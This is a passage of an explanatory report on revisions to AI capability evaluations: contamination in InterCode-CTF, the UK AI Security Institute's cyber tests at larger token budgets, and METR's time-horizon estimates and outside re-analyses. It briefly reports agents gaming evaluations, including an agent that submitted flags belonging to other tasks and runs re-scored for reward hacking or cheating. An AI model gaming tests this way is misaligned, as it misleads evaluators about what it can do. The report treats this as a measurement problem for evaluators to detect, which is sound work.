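The results made Turtayev and colleagues suspicious because an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo had occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. In one case, an agent visited a web address that appeared only in another task and found that task's flag.

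They therefore told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and gave it 12 turns for each. It got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, so Turtayev and colleagues thought the tasks were easy. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, but that the improvement from better agents was real.

If all nine were among the agent's 81 successes and memory alone explained them, 72 would remain, or 85% of the 85 tasks. That is a safer lower bound than 95%, but the check only detects flags that a model can produce without doing the work. A model that had read a published solution might remember the method but still need several commands to carry it out, and the check would miss this. For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,188 published solutions from 543 competitions as training material, excluding the competitions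 that their test tasks came from.

Palisade's experiments support revising GPT-4's score from 40 to 53 of the same 85 tasks, with the entire increase coming from repeated attempts. They didn't try GPT-4 in the new scaffold, so how many more tasks it could have solved is unknown. They didn't test Gemini 1.0, and its 29% remains unrevised. The evidence for a revision is far stronger for GPT-4o, which went from 26 tasks to 79 without help from another model. Judging GPT-4o by the original scaffold would have missed about two-thirds of what it could do on this benchmark.

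### What became of the benchmarks

Later work with InterCode-CTF also used training to elicit capabilities. Zhuo and colleagues had a language model turn the published solutions into simulated hacking sessions, and trained other models on the successful ones. The single-attempt success rate of Qwen3-32B, an open model, rose from 65.9% to 82.4%. Some of that gain came from new knowledge in the solutions, so it is only partly a better measurement of the original model. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues allowed no outside help and only eight hours on one high-end graphics processor. Their methods included repeated and longer attempts, and letting the model rewrite its prompts, retrain on its successes and redesign its workflow. They kept 36 tasks separate for the final test, and still improved an agent based on an open Qwen model by more than 40% relative to its baseline.

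These two teams used 91 and 90 tasks, Palisade used 85, and Google DeepMind used 81, so an InterCode-CTF percentage is hard to interpret without the list of tasks it covers.

By mid-2025, Google had reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that InterCode-CTF was largely saturated, with little difference between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models when one success in 5 to 30 attempts counted as a solution. Google used the test mainly to rule out dangerous abilities, because a model that failed such easy tasks could not automate a whole cyberattack, but passing them didn't show that it could. Meta had replaced its own suite with *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024).

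The solved tasks may still be useful, because the transcripts contain more information than the scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a language model to compare how different models solved tasks from InterCode-CTF and Cybench, a harder collection. The comparisons were then used to predict the models' ability on tasks that earlier models had not mastered. For cyber tasks, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.39 for assuming that each new model was as good as the average earlier one. The method was less reliable in other fields, and in mathematics it badly underestimated the first reasoning models.

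EnIGMA is still used on harder tests, where it scores much lower. *CTFusion* (2026) reports EnIGMA's results with three models on university-level tasks from past competitions and in live contests, with three attempts at each task. EnIGMA averaged 16.3% on the old tasks and 7.2% in the live contests. Contamination may explain part of the gap, because live tasks are too new to be in the training data, but the live contests may also have been harder. The three models ranked in the same order on both.

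## The UK AI Security Institute's tests at larger compute budgets, 2025 and 2026

AISI's standard hacking tests allow a model 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In 2026 the institute published results with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, and models did much better. AISI's estimate of the longest task that frontier models could complete reliably rose from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14. Progress from one generation of models to the next also looked about 60% faster.

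AISI had warned that its earlier figures might be low. In the appendix to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it acknowledged that it often didn't maximise the computing power that models could use during a test.

### How a budget cuts off the longest tasks

An agent typically rereads the history of its attempt before each new command, and everything it reads counts towards the token budget. Once that history is 50,000 tokens long, every further command uses at least another 50,000, so a budget of 2.5 million tokens allows at most 50 more commands. Any model, however skilled, would therefore run out of tokens on a task that takes two hundred commands, though a task that takes ten would fit easily.

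For AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), researchers measured how token use grows with the length of a task. They used 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete. For each task, they took the successful run with the fewest tokens and compared it with the time a skilled person would need. The relation is a power law,

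tokens ≈ k × (human time)^a, with a between roughly 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that is twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens follow this pattern, which suggests that the increase comes mainly from work the task requires rather than from waste.

AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. These rise more steeply than they would under the fitted exponents. Even with a = 1, a 40-hour task would need only 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, not a thousand times as many. The exponents come from a technical paper that AISI described in July as forthcoming. Individual tasks vary considerably around the fitted line.

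Newer models can also need fewer tokens. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Claude Mythos Preview used no more than 2.5 million tokens on any attempt to solve the institute's six hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and every attempt succeeded. But no model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

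To measure the effect of the budget, testers give each attempt a large one and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The score at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = (attempts that succeeded within t tokens) / (all attempts).

One set of long runs also gives a score for every smaller budget, provided the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. The score cannot fall as the budget grows. If it is still rising at the cap, some unfinished attempts would probably have succeeded with more tokens, so the score at the cap is only a lower bound. Cheating would undermine that bound, so the institute reviews the transcripts behind its published estimates by hand, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

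### The March 2026 study with Irregular

Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely changed results. Many models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a failure, so their scores levelled off early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) presents evidence that this had changed. AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private cyber tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI capped tokens at 50 million, and Irregular capped turns at 1,000. Both condensed the earlier history as a run went on.

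Older and newer models both improved, but the newer ones made better use of the extra tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks for the first time only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester with a 10-million-token cap would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling, whether from 2 to 4 million tokens or from 50 to 100 million, would add about 5.4 points.

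Single runs remained affordable. At the 50-million-token cap, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Repeated runs are what make testing expensive. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model. Prices also differ widely between models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

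Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. This cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. AISI recommends looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest, to avoid overspending. But a tester who stops there will miss tasks that a model can solve only at a higher cost, which a well-funded attacker might pay.

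The study had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. AISI also couldn't determine how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already shown that the scaffold can matter a great deal. AISI spent two weeks developing a new scaffold on a separate set of tasks, and it raised one model's cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an untuned scaffold needed, which made it equivalent to an almost eightfold increase in the token budget at that success rate.

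### Which other tests respond to more tokens

The July study extended the comparison to software, mathematics, academic questions and medicine. Raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, AISI found a gain of about 22% with up to 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria to score answers to medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

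McFadyen and colleagues give the detailed results in the first of the two technical papers behind the July study. They tested six models, with ten attempts per task, and calculated how much each benchmark's average score rose as the budget increased past the largest that other testers typically allow.

| Benchmark | Largest typical budget, tokens | Budget tested, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
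|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small software gains in the table are compatible with the 25% figure. Typical budgets start at about half a million tokens for one software benchmark and one million for the other, so most of the improvement lies within the range that testers already use. A test misses much of it at the low end of that range and almost none at the high end. Readers often can't tell which end a test used, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for these benchmarks and the cyber tests gave no token limit.

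In March, AISI had already cited results from METR suggesting that some software tasks don't benefit from very large budgets. The SWE-Bench Pro result also suggests this. The testers' software stopped most unsuccessful runs on that benchmark before they used all their tokens, because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. The same was true of FrontierMath and HealthBench. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, more than a third of the unsuccessful runs used the whole budget.

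Much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam depended on feedback. Letting the model answer again added 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even without feedback, a run counted as solved if any of its answers was correct, so these scores describe what a user could get if they recognised the right answer on sight. That assumption is realistic for a hacker, but much less so for someone who asks an expert question because they don't know the answer.

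The HealthBench plateau applies to one long attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts and counted only the best, the share of tasks above a threshold score rose from 50% to 78%. Some of this increase may be due to grading errors. The model that graded the answers gave 17% of those checked a score more than 0.2 too high, on a scale where 1 is normally the maximum. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out because a similar share of scores was too low, but they don't cancel out when only the best of ten attempts counts.

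On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI wants to predict scores at such large budgets from runs with smaller token budgets. The obvious method is to fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) suggests that this may be unreliable. The study tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, using from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measured performance in Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Making more independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the side with ten times as many attempts is ten times as likely to have the best one. The agents kept improving throughout, but their gain per tenfold increase peaked and then shrank. A line fitted to the steep part of the curve would therefore overestimate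 performance at very large budgets.

### Revisions of the cyber doubling time

AISI has published several estimates of how quickly the time horizon doubles on its hacking tasks. Most measure the horizon at an 80% chance of success instead of the usual 50%. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

| Date of estimate | Models covered | Token cap | Doubling time |
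|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | – | 8 months |
| February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 2.5 million | 4.7 months |
| July 2026 | Previous year | 2.5 million | 67 to 91 days |
| July 2026 | Previous year | 50 million | 40 to 50 days |

The figures in days come from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. They are consistent with AISI's own statement that the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger cap.

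Several things changed between AISI's doubling-time estimates of 8 months and 4.7 months. The later estimate included newer models, and it started with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, leaving out the slower progress before that. The first estimate also relied on experts' guesses about how long each task would take, whereas by May 2026 AISI had timed people on more than a third of the tasks. AISI hasn't published how much each change affected the estimate. It had called 8 months an upper bound, so a shorter doubling time didn't contradict it. The later figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

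Other estimates for a similar period are close to this. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The research firm Lyptus found 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

AISI's estimate fell from 4.7 months to 67–91 days while the token cap stayed at 2.5 million, so the cap can't explain the change. AISI had restricted the fit to the previous year, when models improved unusually fast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, had already far exceeded the 4.7-month trend under the same cap. In May, AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Their results changed the estimate of how fast the frontier was moving without changing the older models' horizons.

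AISI's estimate of the doubling time for models' time horizons fell from 67–91 days to 40–50 days under a higher token cap. AISI compared the two caps over the same period, so this is the clearest revision of the trend due to measurement alone. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

A larger cap makes the trend steeper only if newer models gain more from it than older ones. If it multiplied every horizon by seven, the line would move up without getting steeper. The published figures imply that the models at the start of the year gained very little on this measure. With a doubling time of 79 days, the middle of the range for the smaller cap, the horizon doubles 4.6 times in a year, and a trend 60% steeper gives 7.4 doublings. The additional 2.8 doublings multiply the horizon by about seven,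 which accounts for the entire increase from 2 to 14 hours at the frontier.

The 2-hour and 14-hour figures are uncertain. In May, AISI's longest hacking task took an expert 12 hours, so unless the institute has since added longer ones, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it tested. AISI also said in May that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons. In July it used a penalised fit, a method that keeps the estimate finite even when a model succeeds at nearly everything. In that case, the estimate depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

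The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with the May results. Under the 2.5-million-token cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of the six tasks longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview did so on all six. Failures on shorter tasks or the new fitting method could have lowered the estimate, but AISI doesn't explain the difference. The extra tasks that models solved with larger budgets are strong evidence for the direction of the revision, but its size depends on a handful of long tasks.

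AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap to compare new models with old ones. In July 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For its hacking tasks, AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. A cap can therefore give a usable ranking of models even when it is much too low to show what they can do.

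## METR's time horizons, 2025 and 2026

METR introduced the time horizon as a measure of AI ability in March 2025. It reported, based mainly on software tasks, that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has since revised many of its figures. New tasks and new testing software raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and more than halved its estimate for one version of GPT-4, and fixing a statistical mistake lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by about two and a half hours. The estimated growth rate has changed less than the estimates for individual models, though it depends on the starting year.

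### How METR estimates a horizon

To find out how long each task takes a person, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to new employees or freelancers, because they know less about the job than someone who does it every day. If nobody produces a usable time, METR uses an estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

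METR then runs each model on every task, usually six to eight times. It chooses the scaffold using a small separate set of tasks, checks that the token budget was large enough, and re-scores runs in which reviewers find reward hacking.

For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the probability p of success on a task of length t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve is easier to use in terms of odds: p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, so

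80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR chooses the h and β that make the recorded results most likely. If S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, this means maximising the sum, over all tasks, of

w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)].

Each task's weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

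METR first reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, according to a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two numbers determine the logistic curve relating the probability of success to the logarithm of task length. Its slope, β, is about 0.81, since 25/137 = (1/4)^(1/β). The odds of success on an eight-hour task are therefore (137/480)^0.81, or 0.36, which is a probability of 26%, compared with 94% on a five-minute task.

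A model's chance of completing a particular task as long as its 50% horizon may be far from 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate the effect of chance. METR draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to each resampled dataset, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval, which was 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. The bootstrap treats the human times as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

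METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of record-setting models' time horizons, plotted against their release dates.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its first set of estimates, Time Horizon 1, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also changed the definition, the human completion time or both for 53 tasks. The tasks that METR modified or removed were generally confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built itself, to Inspect, which AISI developed.

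| Model | Time Horizon 1, minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
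| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Only one of these new estimates, for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, falls outside its old interval, and only barely. But the changes are large compared with the pace of progress. METR now estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the 55% increase in GPT-5's estimate equals nearly three months of progress.

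The additional long tasks made the highest estimates more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26.

The revision lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to that of the March 2023 GPT-4 rose from 54 to 91.

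| Period | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1 | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes the change since 2023 as 20% faster progress. More exactly, the doubling time is 21% shorter, so there are about 26% more doublings per year.

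The new figure of 131 days lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weaker support than it seems. The interval shows how much the doubling time might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the revision makes the estimate more accurate but also partly changes what METR is estimating.

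Some readers saw a much larger acceleration. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, contrasted the old growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year with roughly tenfold a year since 2024. Most of that difference comes from the starting date. Even on the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or tenfold growth a year. The new tasks and infrastructure account only for the further drop to 89 days.

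### The effect of the new infrastructure

METR tested three models with both sets of tasks on both Vivaria and Inspect, which makes it possible to separate the two changes.

| Model and infrastructure | Old tasks, minutes | New tasks, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Vivaria | 9.2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, Inspect | 6.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Vivaria | 56 | 56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Inspect | 59 | 57 |
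| o3, Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| o3, Inspect | 78 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's estimated time horizon by 22 minutes on Vivaria and 41 on Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones, so the new tasks explain o3's higher estimate. GPT-4o's result is less clear, because switching to Inspect lowered its horizon by a third on the old tasks but by only a minute on the new ones.

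METR compared two more models on the old tasks alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes on Vivaria to 164 on Inspect, and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Among the five models, only GPT-4o and o3 had success rates that differed between Vivaria and Inspect by more than chance would explain, and both did better on Vivaria. METR concluded that its old scaffold had for some reason elicited slightly better performance from them.

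GPT-5 wasn't part of this comparison, so it isn't known how much of the 55% increase in its estimate came from the tasks, the infrastructure or chance. The infrastructure didn't contribute to the 35% fall in the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR had run that model on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it.

### Models that METR could not test again

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in Time Horizon 1. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR skipped others because they were far from the frontier when released and were unlikely to affect the trend.

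METR's doubling time since 2019 barely changed, but the new calculation still uses the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which weakens the evidence for the long-term trend. The horizons of both versions of GPT-4 fell substantially on the new tasks. If those of the three earlier models had fallen even more, the long-term trend would be steeper. The trend line also fits slightly less well than before, as one would expect from combining two different sets of measurements.

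### The regularization mistake

In March 2026, METR found that its software had been multiplying the sum given above by 10, subtracting β², and maximising the result instead of the sum itself. The β² term, a form of regularization, penalised steep slopes, so every curve came out a little too flat.

A flatter curve can raise a strong model's 50% horizon even when its task results stay the same. Suppose a model has many results on tasks of around four hours, which fix its success rate there at 70%, and few results on longer tasks. If the slope β is 1, its 50% horizon is 9.3 hours and its 80% horizon is 2.3 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.8 and the curve still passes through the same point, the 50% horizon rises to 11.5 hours and the 80% horizon falls to 2.0 hours.

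Most of a weak model's results are failures on tasks longer than its 50% horizon. Flattening the curve around those results makes it cross 50% at a shorter task length, so the estimated horizon is too low. Models with horizons near the middle of the suite are less affected because they have plenty of results on tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons.

METR corrected the mistake on 3 March and reported that this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. Opus 4.6, which METR had added to its chart on 20 February at about 14.5 hours, dropped to 11 hours 59 minutes. At a doubling time of 131 days, that drop equals about five weeks of progress. The penalty had inflated strong models' horizons and reduced weak models' horizons, which made growth look slightly too fast.

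### How much other choices matter

The mistake raised the possibility of others. On 20 March, Alexander Barry published an analysis for METR of how much the horizons depended on other choices. Barry concentrated on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, so its estimate was the least constrained by data.

| How the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is calculated | Result |
|---|---|
| As first published, with the penalty | about 14.5 hours |
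| Penalty removed | 12.0 hours |
| Penalty removed, all tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Same slope β for every model | about 8.4 hours |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5.3 hours |

The 9-hour result exposes a flaw in the logistic curve. Counting every short task as solved lowered the model's 50% horizon by a quarter, even though the change can only improve the model's record. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve treats those failures as almost impossible. A failure given a 0.1% chance adds ten times as much to the loss that the fit minimizes as one given a 50% chance. A flatter slope reduces this loss, and for a strong model it also means a longer 50% horizon. With those failures counted as successes, the slope became steeper and the 80% horizon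 nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry tried about ten other curves and fitting methods, some of which allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, the estimated time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted a model's results on it from the rest. Using the same slope for every model gave the best predictions. On that evidence, 8.4 hours is a better estimate for Opus 4.6 than 12.

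The result for private tasks raises the possibility of contamination. METR has published about 15% of its tasks with solutions. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that reduction came from RE-Bench, which consists of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts at four of them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so Barry thinks the successes are probably genuine. Even so, a handful of tasks can change the best model's horizon by almost five hours.

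### Errors in the human times

Barry was least sure about the effect of errors in the human times. About 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks with no measured time, 80% of the estimates used were within a factor of four.

These errors don't simply cancel out. Because very long tasks are rare, a task that METR lists at 20 hours is more likely to have an overestimated time than an underestimated one. If its true length is ten hours, a model that solves it appears more capable than it is. A hard task whose listed time is too short makes a model that fails it seem unreliable on easy work, which lowers the model's 80% horizon.

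To estimate the size of the effect, Barry used SIMEX, which adds more random error to the human times, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates backwards to what they would be with no error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7.6, but the extrapolation is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contained, the effect ranged from none to a 150% increase in the horizon. A simpler check, limiting all task lengths to eight hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

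Most of the changes Barry tried reduced recent 50% horizons and raised 80% horizons, and most results stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals. Barry still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But the lower 50% horizons suggest that the 12-hour estimate was more likely too high than too low for this set of tasks.

### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, counted 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

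At the start of 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, about five hours, the essay's author predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, already more than the long-term trend implied. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, the author no longer thought it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

METR can't estimate a model's 50% horizon unless the model fails enough tasks. If it passes everything, the fit keeps improving as the horizon grows, so the best estimate is infinite. METR's longest tasks were under 30 hours. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Above that level, the estimate depends largely on the shape of the curve.

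METR published an expanded set of tests on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks take people much longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

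Faisal compares the new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, with about four months on the original chart. But METR's original estimate was seven months. The four-month figure is close to the 131-day doubling time since 2023 in January's Time Horizon 1.1. The new doubling time is shorter than that but longer than the 89 days since 2024 in the same release, so whether progress has sped up depends on the starting date. The new tasks could also have changed the rate, as new tasks did in January.

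METR also tested models on work that requires judgement and can't be checked automatically. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon therefore applies to tasks with checkable results, and models may fail much shorter tasks of other kinds.

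### Re-analyses by outsiders

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. Using METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1, they replaced the straight line with a flexible curve relating a task's length to its difficulty for AI systems. The curve was close to straight overall, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is only slightly harder for a model.

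Progress within the flat region therefore means less than it appears to on the chart. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The two GPT-4 estimates that METR lowered to about 3.5 minutes are in this region, where the time humans take on a task is a poor guide to what a model can do.

Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent. If attempts were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt for about 60% of tasks, but this happened for 83%. The eighth attempt at a task therefore adds much less information than the first attempt at a new one.

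Nguyen and Fithian tested their two statistical models on task families that they had left out of the fit. Both predicted success better than the best version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the new and old curves are nearly the same. The re-analysis therefore changes the estimates for the GPT-4 generation much more than those for the current frontier. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

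They also calculated an ability score for each AI model that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of relative ability even where its figures in minutes are wrong. This may not remain true for week-long tasks, because difficulty may rise at a different rate beyond the lengths already tested.

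ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in the human task completion times. Including uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

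METR's average human times leave out people who tried a task and failed, although their failures suggest that the task takes longer than the successful times indicate. Accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Barry had not modelled them, and the correction for random error in the human times lowered horizons. The two effects could largely offset each other, so although Barry's other tests tended to lower the 50% horizon, they are not strong evidence that the true figure is lower.

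The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This is because an error that scales every human time by the same factor also scales every horizon by that factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't rule out. The listed times for those tasks would then be too short, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

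These checks give much stronger support for rapid exponential growth on METR's kind of task than for any particular horizon in hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes how far that growth extends to ordinary work. It compares extrapolated METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

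The comparison doesn't revise any of METR's estimates, because Naam did not re-analyse METR's data and the extrapolated horizons come from a separate index of AI capabilities. Some of the gap is unsurprising, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The slower growth is harder to explain by the difference in tasks. Staff may be giving better models harder jobs, which would hold down the internal figures, or progress on clearly defined tasks may carry over to everyday research only slowly.

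## SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

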